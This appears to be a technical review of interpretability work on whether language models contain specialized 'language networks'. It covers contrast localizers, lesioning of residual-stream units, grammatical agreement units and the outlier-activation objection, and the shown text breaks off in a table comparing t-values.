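# Single neurons, sparse features and subspaces as units of functional specialization in language models

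## Functional specialization and the units in which it can be sought

A system is functionally specialized when different parts of it serve different functions, so that each function depends much more on its own part than on the others. Neuroscientists have looked for functional specialization in the brain since the nineteenth century. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks work internally, now look for it in large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of a text. Standard language models are not designed with separate modules for grammar or arithmetic. Researchers therefore have to test whether training produces such specialization anyway, and the answer depends partly on what they count as a part of the model.

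A single language model can both write grammatical sentences and do sums. It continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular, and "86 + 15 =" with "101". Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave models both kinds of problem as pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "the key" and "the keys", or 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A model handles all of these prompts with the same set of weights. The question is whether one part of the network handles subject-verb agreement and another handles addition, so that an experimenter could disable either and leave the other working.

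### The human language network

The question of functional specialization, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it, comes from neuroscience. Every typical adult brain contains a set of frontal and temporal areas, in most people on the left side, that respond strongly to language. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reviews the evidence that these areas form one network. They respond to speech, writing and sign, they are active in both comprehension and production, and their activity is highly correlated. Researchers can find the network in a single person with a few minutes of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), by comparing responses to sentences with responses to matched stimuli that lack meaning, such as lists of invented words. The network is defined by its function rather than its position. After early damage to the left hemisphere,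 it can develop in the right one with no discernible effect on behaviour.

Two other human brain networks recur in the research on language models. The multiple-demand network, in frontal, parietal and temporal regions of both hemispheres, responds more strongly the harder a task is, whether spatial, verbal or mathematical. The theory-of-mind network, mainly at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes and along the midline, responds when a person reasons about someone's mental states. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) summarizes how the three networks differ. The language network responds to sentences but not to mathematics. The multiple-demand network responds to mathematics and logic but not to language or social reasoning, and the theory-of-mind network responds to social reasoning but not to language or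 demanding executive tasks. In a human reader, the sentence about the keys would therefore engage largely different tissue from the sum.

### Selectivity and double dissociation

Brain-scanning results of this sort establish selectivity, meaning a stronger response to one class of inputs than to a control class. Specialization is a stronger claim, because it concerns what a function depends on. An area may respond to sentences only because it receives signals from the areas that process them, in which case losing it would leave the person unimpaired. An area may also respond about equally to sentences and sums but still be necessary for processing one of them.

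The accepted test is therefore an intervention called a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs one function and spares another, while damage to part B does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call this the gold standard in neuroscience but note that researchers mostly use selectivity as a proxy.

One half of the evidence on grammar and arithmetic comes from *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005), a study of three men with large lesions in the left hemisphere. When asked to match sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" to pictures, the men got between 32 and 49 of 100 right, where guessing gives 50. Yet they could add, subtract, multiply and divide. They could also handle problems in which order and nesting matter as they do in sentences,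 such as 59 − 13 against 13 − 59, or expressions with embedded brackets. All three still understood some single words, so the cases separate arithmetic from grammar but not from language as a whole.

Such cases alone do not show that grammar and arithmetic rely on separate resources. If both drew on one resource and the grammar tests demanded more of it, partial damage would abolish grammar first and leave arithmetic intact, as in the three men. Patients with the opposite pattern, impaired arithmetic and intact grammar, are evidence against this explanation, because the grammar tests cannot demand both more and less of the resource than the arithmetic tests.

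In *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia*, Rath, Domahs and colleagues (2015) review patients of that opposite kind, who failed at simple arithmetic but could still understand spoken language or sort words by meaning. On tasks that involve the meaning of numbers and words, five of the reviewed results showed better performance with numbers and five with words. On tasks that compare numbers with single letters, such as reciting, reading aloud and writing, eleven findings showed better performance with numbers and none with letters, so difficulty could still explain the advantage for numbers over letters. Rath and colleagues also caution that the tests were often poorly matched. For example, one patient who had lost arithmetic facts could still retrieve words, but the word test used tasks like naming pictures, which is rather different from recalling that seven eights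 are fifty-six.

In a larger study, *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025) tested 104 people after a left-hemisphere stroke. People with more severe aphasia (the loss of language after brain damage) were worse with exact numbers, and the lesions associated with the two deficits overlapped considerably. The ability to judge which of two clouds of dots was larger showed no such relation. This is evidence against a clean separation of language from exact arithmetic, but it is weaker than it looks. Two of the tests used for the exact-number score required understanding spoken numbers, and people could not use pen and paper in the calculation tests, as Varley's patients could. A stroke can also destroy neighbouring areas together, so deficits may be correlated across patients even if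 the functions do not share tissue.

The language network has critics. A published reply to the review of the network, *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025), disputes that a small, segregated set of regions carries language and argues that functional localization does not adequately explain how the brain relates to behaviour. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that others object to the heavy reliance on fMRI selectivity. Hanna and colleagues take no side and borrow only the hypothesis, which they test in models.

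That is reasonable, because the criterion of double dissociation does not depend on who is right about the brain, and a model is far easier to lesion. Neurologists have to work with the damage that strokes and injuries cause. An experimenter with a language model can ablate any activation, by replacing it with zero, its average or its value on another input, and then run the same model on every task. An ablation can show that a task needs the ablated parts. As Hanna and colleagues point out, it does not show that those parts suffice for the task, or that the experimenter has found all the relevant ones.

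### The size of the part

A brain region that looks like one part at a coarse scale may be two at a finer one. Researchers long disputed whether Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, serves language in particular or demanding tasks in general. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, scanned forty adults, analysed each brain separately and found two adjacent subregions. In the front portion of the area, the language-selective subregion responded no more to hard sums than to easy ones (a difference of −0.02 per cent in the fMRI signal), while the difference in the domain-general subregion was 0.49 per cent. An analysis that averaged over the whole area, or aligned different people's brains point by point, would tend to blur the two into a single region that appeared to respond to both language and demanding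 tasks in general.

The opposite mistake is to choose parts that are too small. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson write that limited lesions within the human language network do not lead to severe or lasting deficits, and they suggest that no individual part of it may be critical because its regions have similar functional profiles. A network can thus be specialized as a whole even if a person can lose any one piece of it without losing language. Someone studying a language model, where the candidate parts are numbers inside a computation, can make either mistake.

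### Inside one transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token itself, and each block adds its output to it. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has about eight billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 blocks.

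Call the vector x as it enters a block. The block then does the following (leaving out a rescaling step that precedes each layer):

1. An attention layer combines information from this position and earlier ones into a vector a. The stream becomes x + a.
2. A feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), multiplies x + a by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to the result, which gives a hidden vector h. In most models h has several times as many entries as the stream.
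3. A second matrix turns h back into a vector m of the stream's own length. The stream leaves the block as x + a + m.

Many current models, Llama among them, compute h as a product of two such transformations, but this changes nothing in the layout.

Researchers can read activations at several points in a block, and three matter most in the search for specialization: the residual stream at the end of the block (x + a + m), the hidden MLP neurons (h), and the MLP output (m). The stream and the MLP output both have 4,096 entries in Llama 3 8B, and entry 700 of m adds to entry 700 of the stream. The MLP output is the contribution of one layer in one block, whereas the stream also includes everything added before it. After block 20, each entry of the stream is the starting value plus forty contributions, two from each block.

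In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) read the residual stream after each block, so they count 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units in Llama 3 8B. These units are not all separate components, since entry 700 after block 21, for example, is entry 700 after block 20 plus whatever block 21 added.

The second matrix of an MLP block assigns each neuron a fixed vector of 4,096 numbers, and the neuron's activation sets how much of that vector the block adds to the stream. One neuron can therefore affect every coordinate of the stream, and each coordinate sums contributions from every MLP neuron in the layers below. Ablating a neuron removes only its own term from these sums, whereas ablating a coordinate removes the whole sum at that coordinate.

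### Four candidate grains

The literature has looked for specialization in four kinds of part, or at four grains.

A **residual-stream coordinate** is one entry of the running vector at a given block. It is the easiest quantity to record and exists in every transformer.

An **MLP neuron** is one entry of the hidden vector h, taken after the nonlinearity.

A **sparse-autoencoder feature** is one entry in a large dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that researchers train to reconstruct an activation vector as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Each feature has a direction (a weighted combination of units) and an activation, which measures how strongly that direction is present in the vector.

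A **subspace** is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. It can involve every unit in a layer and still have far fewer dimensions than the layer.

The coordinates and the MLP neurons are already part of the model, but sparse features and subspaces have to be fitted, which requires the researcher to choose a dictionary size for the features or a number of dimensions for the subspace.

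Researchers apply the words "unit" and "neuron" to different objects, which causes persistent confusion. AlKhamissi and colleagues use "unit" for a residual-stream coordinate. Hanna and colleagues, discussing the same work, call these coordinates neurons. Han and colleagues do too, although the neurons they study themselves are MLP neurons. Saha and colleagues use both words for the coordinates of whatever representation they analyse, which in their language models is usually a late layer averaged over all the tokens of a sentence. Two results about "language neurons" may therefore concern quantities that differ in number, position and what happens when an experimenter deletes them. In this report, "unit" means any single coordinate of the model's internal activations, identified each time as an MLP neuron or a residual-stream coordinate.

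### Two separate questions

Asking whether a model's functions are separable is not the same as asking whether the separation shows in single units. A small example makes the difference plain. Suppose that g records whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, that s records a digit of a sum, and that two residual-stream coordinates hold

u = g + s and v = g − s.

Both coordinates vary with grammar and both vary with arithmetic, so neither is specialized. Suppose also that later blocks compute the grammatical number as (u + v)/2, which equals g, and the digit as (u − v)/2, which equals s. Setting u to zero changes these results to (g − s)/2 and (s − g)/2, which impairs both functions. Setting v to zero also impairs both. Removing g from both coordinates leaves s and −s, so agreement fails but addition still works. Removing s has the opposite effect. The two directions therefore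 show a complete double dissociation, even though no single unit is specialized for either function.

Saha and colleagues base their argument on the point that a network's computation can be modular (divided into functionally independent parts) even if its individual neurons are not specialized. They see a possible parallel in the brain. Extensive work on the human language network has found no reliable separation of syntax from meaning in single voxels, the small volumes of tissue that fMRI measures, which leaves open whether the two are separate at some other level of description. Another reason single units can carry several functions is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

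A failed search among single units is therefore weak evidence that grammar and arithmetic are inseparable in a model. A search among subspaces is more likely to succeed by accident, because freely chosen directions offer many more ways to fit a chance pattern than the model's existing coordinates do. The decisive test is to ablate the chosen directions and measure the effect on data that was not used to choose them.

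## Selecting language units by contrasting sentences with non-words

The simplest way to look for specialization in a language model is to rank its existing units by how differently they respond to two kinds of input. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this with the same comparison and materials that neuroscientists use to find a person's language network. Their procedure, a contrast localizer, picks the units whose activation differs most between a target condition and a matched control. The units are residual-stream coordinates, not MLP neurons.

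### How the localizer works

The stimuli are 240 English sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. One such string begins "REDENTION ZOOD CRE", an example from *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), which applies the contrast to brain data. For a language model, the procedure has four steps:

1. The experimenter runs the model on all 480 stimuli, cut to at most twelve tokens so that the two conditions have similar lengths.
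2. At the last token of each stimulus, the experimenter records every coordinate of the residual stream after every block and takes its absolute value, so that −3 counts as a stronger response than 2.
3. For each coordinate, a Welch's t-test compares the 240 values for sentences with the 240 values for non-words.
4. The experimenter ranks the coordinates of all blocks together by their t-values and keeps the top 1 per cent.

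The t-value of a coordinate is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m₁ is its mean absolute activation on sentences, s₁ the standard deviation and n₁ the number of sentences, and m₂, s₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for non-words. The numerator measures how much more strongly the coordinate responds to sentences. The denominator measures how uncertain that difference is, given how much the response varies within each condition.

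Take entry 700 of the stream after block 20, with invented numbers. Suppose that its absolute activation averages 0.90 on sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.40, and 0.60 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Then

t = (0.90 − 0.60) / √(0.40²/240 + 0.30²/240) = 0.30 / 0.0323 ≈ 9.3.

Suppose that another coordinate averages 10 on sentences and 9 on non-words, with standard deviations of 8 and 6. The difference is more than three times as large as in the previous example, but t is only about 1.5 because the responses vary so much between stimuli. The procedure can therefore rank a small, consistent difference above a larger, more variable one.

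The procedure also misses some units that separate the two conditions well. A coordinate that is always close to −2 on sentences and close to 2 on non-words distinguishes them perfectly but gets a t-value near zero, because step 2 discards the sign. Coordinates that respond more strongly to non-words get negative t-values and are never selected.

The localizer selects the top-ranked 1 per cent of units rather than those above a threshold, so it always returns a "language network", whether or not the model has one. This gives 1,310 units in Llama 3.1 8B and 368 in Google's much smaller Gemma 2B. Requiring statistical significance would not be a strict test either. With 240 stimuli in each condition, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation gives a t-value of about 2.2, which is significant by the usual standard for a single test. The evidence for specialization has to come from how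 the selected units respond to other inputs and from which abilities the model loses when they are disabled.

### Location and response profile

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the localizer to 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The selected units cluster in certain layers. Their distribution stays similar after instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, so it seems to arise when the model first learns to predict text.

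Some clustering is expected because successive blocks add to the same coordinates. A coordinate that responds to sentences after block 20 will often still do so after block 21, and the localizer then counts it as two units. The 1,310 units in Llama 3.1 8B may therefore involve far fewer distinct coordinates.

To see what the selected units respond to, AlKhamissi and colleagues presented ten of the models with new stimuli of four kinds, which neuroscientists use to separate words from grammar:

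| Condition | Familiar words | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | yes | yes |
| Scrambled sentences | yes | no |
| Jabberwocky (sentences with invented content words, such as "pront" and "blay") | no | yes |
| Scrambled jabberwocky | no | no |

The human language network responds most strongly to sentences, less to scrambled sentences and jabberwocky, and least to scrambled jabberwocky. The selected units, averaged across the ten models, follow a similar pattern, whereas randomly chosen units do not. The selected units also respond more to sentences than to arithmetic equations, C++ code and random strings of characters.

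The localizer selected units that respond more to sentences than to non-words, so the results for these two conditions show only that the preference carries over to new examples. The intermediate conditions are more informative because the localizer did not use them. They suggest that familiar words and sentence structure each contribute to the response. The results for arithmetic and code are also new information, and are evidence against the units responding to any well-formed input. These results measure the units' selectivity, but they don't show what the model needs the units for.

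### Lesions

To test whether the models depend on these units, AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the most selective 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 per cent of units in ten models. For comparison, they ablated the same number of units drawn at random from the rest, with three draws per model. They tested the models on three benchmarks. SyntaxGym has 30 tests of syntactic knowledge. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, with only one sentence acceptable. GLUE has eight tasks of broader language understanding, such as judging whether a review is positive. In all three, the model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability.

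With 1 per cent of the selected units ablated, the models could hardly produce text. Mistral 7B, which normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" instead. With 1 per cent of random units ablated, it still completed the sentence correctly. Averaging the scores that AlKhamissi and colleagues report for the ten models gives the following percentages:

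| Benchmark | Intact | 0.125% selected | 0.125% random | 1% selected | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8 | 62.8 | 80.4 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP | 82.7 | 71.7 | 82.5 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE | 56.5 | 48.5 | 56.2 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

At 0.125 per cent, the effect size (Cohen's d, a difference in means divided by the standard deviation) was 0.8 for the selected units, which is large by convention, and 0.1 for random ones, which is negligible. At 1 per cent, four models scored between 49 and 54 per cent on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50.

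These averages combine very different results from individual models. In Gemma 2B, ablating just 46 selected units reduced the mean score on the three benchmarks from 69.7 to 45.4. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating 163 units reduced it only from 77.1 to 75.4, although ablating the full 1 per cent reduced it to 55.9. The damage also varied by task. Within GLUE, performance fell much more on judging a sentence's acceptability or sentiment than on two tasks that require inferences from a text. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tasks may rely on units that are not specific to language.

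These lesions show that the selected units matter much more than random ones for language tasks. Specialization also requires that the units matter less for other tasks, which the lesions do not show. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units fails at every task posed in words, because it cannot understand the problem. Hanna and colleagues offer a different explanation for the damage, that the localizer selects outlier units rather than a language network.

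### Fit to brain recordings

AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared the selected units with the human language network. They fitted a regularized linear regression that uses a model's activations on a sentence to predict a person's brain activity while reading the same sentence, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity on held-out sentences. They used two datasets, one from five people who each read 1,000 short sentences and one from fifteen people who read short passages.

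The selected units predicted brain activity better than random units only when the regression used very few of them. On the passages, the advantage was significant for the top 0.03 and 0.06 per cent of units (p = 0.001 and 0.004 in a permutation test) but for no larger set. On the single sentences, it was significant up to 0.25 per cent and absent at 0.5 and 1 per cent. The lesions used between 0.125 and 1 per cent of units, so the set with the largest effect on behaviour predicted brain activity no better than a random set of the same size. A large random sample of units probably contains most of the information a linear regression needs, wherever that information originates.

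Similarity to brain recordings is weak evidence that training has produced a specialized part. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues noted in an earlier paper, *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network* (2024), that even untrained models can predict brain activity reasonably well. In *New preprint* (2024), an announcement from their university, EPFL, the researchers attribute this to tokenization (dividing text into tokens) and aggregation (combining information across tokens), neither of which requires the model to have learned anything about language.

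### Reasoning and theory of mind

If the localizer can find a language network, it might also find counterparts of the brain's multiple-demand and theory-of-mind networks. For the multiple-demand network, which responds more strongly to harder tasks, AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones. The hard problems added or subtracted numbers between 100 and 200, and the easy ones used numbers up to 20. For the theory-of-mind network, they contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten stories about an outdated photograph, map or sign. All the stories involve a representation that no longer matches the world, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. For both networks, they averaged activations over all the tokens of a stimulus instead of using only the last token.

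They then ablated the top 1 per cent of units in ten instruction-tuned models. To test the effect of losing multiple-demand units, they used MATH, a benchmark of 4,914 four-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. They report a specific effect in three models: Llama 2 13B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Phi-3.5-Mini. The effect was clearest in Phi-3.5-Mini, whose accuracy fell from 40.3 to 32.1 per cent but did not fall when they ablated random units instead.

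Even the Phi-3.5-Mini result does not fit the hypothesis well. AlKhamissi and colleagues expected a multiple-demand network to matter more for harder questions, but ablation lowered the model's score by 14 points on the easiest questions and by less than 5 on the hardest. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablation lowered the score by about 9 points whether the units were selected or random. Llama 2 13B scored only 29 per cent before ablation, and guessing gives 25, so its score had little room to fall.

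The results for theory of mind were also mixed. The models were tested on ToMi, a set of generated stories in which someone moves an object and the model has to answer a question about where it is or was. In some stories, a character is absent during the move and so holds a false belief about the object's location. Ablating theory-of-mind units in Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy on false-belief stories from 81 to 65 per cent and left accuracy on true-belief stories unchanged at 75 per cent. Ablating random units reduced accuracy to 77 per cent on false-belief stories and 68 per cent on true-belief stories. This is close to what one would expect if the selected units were specialized for theory of mind, and AlKhamissi and colleagues count four models with an effect of this sort. In Phi-3.5-Mini, however, false-belief accuracy fell from 51 to 18 per cent whether selected or random units were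 ablated. In Qwen2.5-3B, it fell from 82 to 47 per cent when random units were ablated, but only to 77 per cent when selected units were.

The failures may mean that the models lack such networks, or that the contrasts are too crude to find them. The selected theory-of-mind units were scattered across the layers, which AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest may be due to the small number of stories. A t-test on ten stories per condition is much noisier than one on 240 sentences.

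### Units for grammatical agreement

A localizer can also target something much narrower than the difference between sentences and non-words. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) looked for units that respond to particular rules of grammar. They used the 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP, each of which tests one grammatical phenomenon. For subject-verb agreement, for example, the target condition would contain sentences like "The keys are here" and the control condition sentences like "The keys is here". As before, they measured absolute activation at the last token, compared the conditions with Welch's t-test, and selected the top 1 per cent of residual-stream coordinates across all blocks. They applied this procedure to seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

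Kryvosheieva and colleagues first checked whether the selection is reproducible. They split the 1,000 pairs for each phenomenon into two halves, selected units on each half separately and measured the overlap. Averaged over models, the two selections shared between 63 and 95 per cent of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with the 1 per cent expected for two random selections. In a stricter test, they split the pairs into five parts, and between 21 and 84 per cent of the units appeared in all five selections.

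They also ran the procedure on grammatical sentences only, after randomly labelling half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap between halves then fell to 1.03 per cent, which is about chance. If the t-test selected coordinates just because their activations were unusually large or variable, it should have picked the same ones under any labelling. This is evidence that outliers do not explain the grammar units, but it does not settle whether they explain the units selected by the cruder contrast between sentences and non-words.

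Because the sets of units were reproducible, Kryvosheieva and colleagues could test whether different rules involve the same units by comparing all 2,211 pairs of phenomena. The highest overlap, 86 per cent, was between two tests of agreement between determiners and nouns ("these keys" as opposed to "this keys"). One test makes the sentence ungrammatical by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner, so the shared units are unlikely to respond merely to a particular word form. Other pairs of phenomena shared almost no units. No unit in any of the seven models was selected for all 67 phenomena, so there is no sign of a unit for grammar in general.

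The clearest grouping was among three types of agreement. The third type, anaphor agreement, concerns words like "themselves", which have to match the noun they refer to. The table gives the average percentage of selected units that two phenomena share:

| Type of agreement | Same type | Other types of agreement | Other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Subject-verb | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
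| Anaphor | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful functional category in these models. The evidence was weaker for other categories from linguistic theory. For example, two phenomena involving quantifiers shared, on average, no more units with each other than with phenomena from other categories, even though the selection of units for each was reproducible.

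One control in the study complicates the conclusion. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, changing the meaning but not the grammar, and selected units by contrasting the original and altered sentences. These units had a 13.3 per cent overlap with the agreement units. Because this is lower than the overlap between types of agreement, the researchers infer that the agreement units primarily track syntax. But the overlap is only slightly below the figure for anaphor agreement (15.3 per cent) and well above the overlap between agreement and other grammar (5.7 to 8.2 per cent). Some of the shared units may therefore respond to a word that does not fit its sentence, whatever the reason.

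The evidence from other languages is mixed. In Gemma 3 4B, the types of agreement in Russian shared 22 to 26 per cent of their units with one another and 16 to 19 per cent with other Russian grammar, a smaller gap than in English. In Chinese, the types of agreement shared almost no units. Agreement between nouns and classifiers (words placed between a numeral and a noun) had a 0.5 per cent overlap with other types of agreement and 2.1 per cent with the rest of the grammar. The results were more encouraging in a comparison of subject-verb agreement across 57 languages, where languages with similar syntax tended to share more units (a rank correlation of 0.46 over 1,586 pairs).

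The residual stream also mixes the outputs of attention and MLP layers. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran the localizer on each separately, they found the agreement units mostly in MLP outputs. The units for several phenomena that can link distant words, such as the relation between "what" and the gap in "what she bought", were mostly in attention outputs. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) argues that taking activations from whole blocks obscures such differences, and applies the same kind of t-test to MLP neurons instead.

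### Ablating the grammar units

To test whether the models rely on these units, Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected them on half of the pairs for a phenomenon, set them to zero and measured accuracy on the other half. They repeated this for different numbers of units, and once with an average activation in place of zero. Accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points, averaged over phenomena and models:

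| Ablation | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1%, set to an average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Ablating the selected units does more damage than ablating random ones in every row, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the method. At 5 per cent, ablating random units does nearly as much damage, probably because losing so much of the stream disrupts the model in general. When units are set to an average instead of zero, the damage from ablating the selected units stays about the same, while the damage from ablating random units more than triples. This average is a single number computed over all units in all layers, so it can be far from a particular unit's normal value.

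The fall at 1 per cent also varied widely by model. It was 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B and 12.7 in Mistral 7B, but it averaged about 4 points in the other five models and was only 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B. The localizer found reproducible units in all seven, so reproducible selectivity does not guarantee that a model depends much on the units selected. Across phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found no significant relation between how consistently the localizer picked the units for a phenomenon and how much ablating them impaired it (r = 0.16, p = 0.18). Some researchers therefore rank units by their effect on the output from the start.

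### What the procedure assumes

A localizer of this kind can succeed only if the difference between the two conditions is visible in single coordinates. Suppose that sentences and non-words differ by five standard deviations along a direction that weights all 4,096 coordinates of the stream equally, and that noise is independent and equally large in every coordinate. The shift in each coordinate is then only 5/√4096, or about 0.08 standard deviations. With 240 stimuli per condition, the t-statistic would be about 55 along the direction but would average only about 0.9 in a single coordinate (before taking absolute values). The localizer would fill its top 1 per cent with coordinates that scored highest by chance, and the experimenter would miss an almost perfect separation.

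Real models are not as extreme as this. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the selection on new sentences, high-scoring coordinates reappeared, which would not happen if they had scored highest by chance. The difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences must therefore be stronger in some coordinates than in others, but this doesn't show how much of the difference the top 1 per cent captures. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss more distributed representations, and that other coordinate systems might reveal structure that can't be seen in the model's own coordinates. Whether there is any reason to expect a model's functions to align with single coordinates is a separate question.

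The localizer also depends on the control condition matching the target in everything except the function of interest. Non-words differ from sentences in meaning and grammar, but also in familiarity and in how predictable each token is. Cutting the stimuli to twelve tokens adds another difference. A tokenizer usually splits an invented word into more pieces than a common one, so twelve tokens may cover a whole sentence but only the first few non-words, and the last token may fall in the middle of a non-word. The localizer could then mistakenly select a unit that responds to the end of a familiar word. The comparison between hard and easy sums has a similar problem, because the hard ones contain longer numbers.

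In the human brain, neuroscientists have addressed such worries by testing how the areas selected by the contrast respond to music, arithmetic, code and many other tasks. That validation does not transfer to a language model, because the same stimuli may differ for a model in ways that they don't for a human reader. For the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected, the responses to jabberwocky, arithmetic and code provide part of the missing evidence. Minimal pairs are a much tighter control because the two sentences share nearly all their words, but the ungrammatical sentence is still usually the less probable one.

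## What lesioning the selected units does and does not show

Ablating the coordinates that a localizer ranks highest damages a language model far more than ablating random ones. This could mean that the model has a language network, or that the ablation broke something every computation relies on. Telling these apart requires knowing what value replaced the ablated activations, what kinds of units the localizer tends to pick, and what other lesions did to the same model.

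### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

Hanna and colleagues compare three ways to replace a unit's activation. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a dataset. Counterfactual ablation, usually called activation patching, sets it to the value the unit takes on another input, such as "The key on the cabinet" when the original input is "The keys on the cabinet".

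Setting a unit to zero is a neutral way to delete it only if the unit is often near zero. Suppose a residual-stream coordinate averages 20 over all inputs, with a standard deviation of 1, and an MLP neuron in the next block multiplies it by 0.5. The neuron then always receives about 10 from this coordinate, and suppose training has set its other weights accordingly. Setting the coordinate to zero lowers the neuron's input by about 10 whatever the text is, and the neuron may stop responding altogether. The model could then fail at every task, even though the coordinate carried almost no information about the text.

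Mean ablation would set the coordinate to 20. The neuron would still receive its 10, and the model would lose only the small variation around the average, which is the only part that can depend on the input. Hanna and colleagues consider this less harmful but not safe, because an average can also be a value that the unit never takes. For example, a coordinate that is always close to −2 or 2 may average zero.

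Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with one the model produced on another prompt, so no single unit takes a value that the model would never produce. It is a narrower test than lesioning, because it can only reveal units whose activations differ between the two prompts. Patching from "The key" into "The keys" can reveal the units that carry grammatical number, but it would miss a unit that the model needs to process any English text if that unit's activation is the same on both prompts.

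AlKhamissi and colleagues used zero ablation, as did Kryvosheieva and colleagues in their main experiments on grammar.

### Outlier coordinates

Some coordinates are rarely near zero. In most language models, a few entries of the residual stream take values far larger than the rest. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes outlier dimensions, which have extreme values on most inputs, from massive activations, which occur only on particular tokens.

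*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) maps where extreme values occur. In layer outputs, they stay in a few fixed coordinates and appear mostly at the first token of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They arise in the early layers, persist through the middle ones and shrink towards the end. MLP neurons also have extreme values, but only in a few early and late layers. Switching from residual-stream coordinates to MLP neurons therefore doesn't remove the problem.

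The largest activations differ greatly in size between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum absolute activation of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the same paper, values in Llama 3 8B grow gradually from layer to layer and reach a maximum of only 30 to 40 in the final layers.

A large enough outlier affects every other coordinate. Before each attention or MLP layer, most current models divide the whole stream by its root mean square. Take a stream of 4,096 entries in which one entry is 100 and all the others have a magnitude of 1. The root mean square is

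√((4,095 × 1² + 100²) / 4,096) ≈ 1.86.

If the experimenter sets the large entry to zero, the root mean square falls to about 1, and the next layer receives the remaining entries at 1.86 times their previous size. Removing an outlier of 20 would enlarge them by only about 5 per cent.

Outliers can have a function. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* traces the outlier dimensions in the last layer to a simple strategy of predicting frequent words by default. When a frequent word would be inappropriate, the remaining dimensions counteract this default. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests whether massive activations arise only because the residual stream has to serve several purposes at once, by giving models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer. The models rebuilt the same outlier at the start token inside that channel,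 which the paper takes as evidence that the outlier has a function. Ablating such a coordinate may therefore remove something useful, but a default towards frequent words does not amount to a language network.

### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues argue that outlier activations could explain the lesion results of AlKhamissi and colleagues. They note that some outliers are up to 20 times as large as other activations in the same layer, so a method that looks for differences in activation is prone to select them. Models also depend so heavily on outliers that even quantizing them, which means storing their values less precisely, severely degrades performance. A localizer that picked outliers would therefore appear to find units critical for language, whether or not the model had a language network.

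The second step of the argument is well supported, but the first needs a correction. The localizer ranks coordinates by Welch's t, which does not depend on scale, so a coordinate is not selected just because its values are large. Multiplying a coordinate by 20 multiplies both the difference between conditions and the standard deviations by 20, which leaves t unchanged.

The localizer does, however, favour coordinates that stay far from zero, because it takes absolute values before the test. Compare two coordinates that both have a standard deviation of 1:

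| | Mean on sentences | Mean on non-words | Expected t after taking absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate centred on zero | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Coordinate far from zero | 20.2 | 19.8 | 4.4 |

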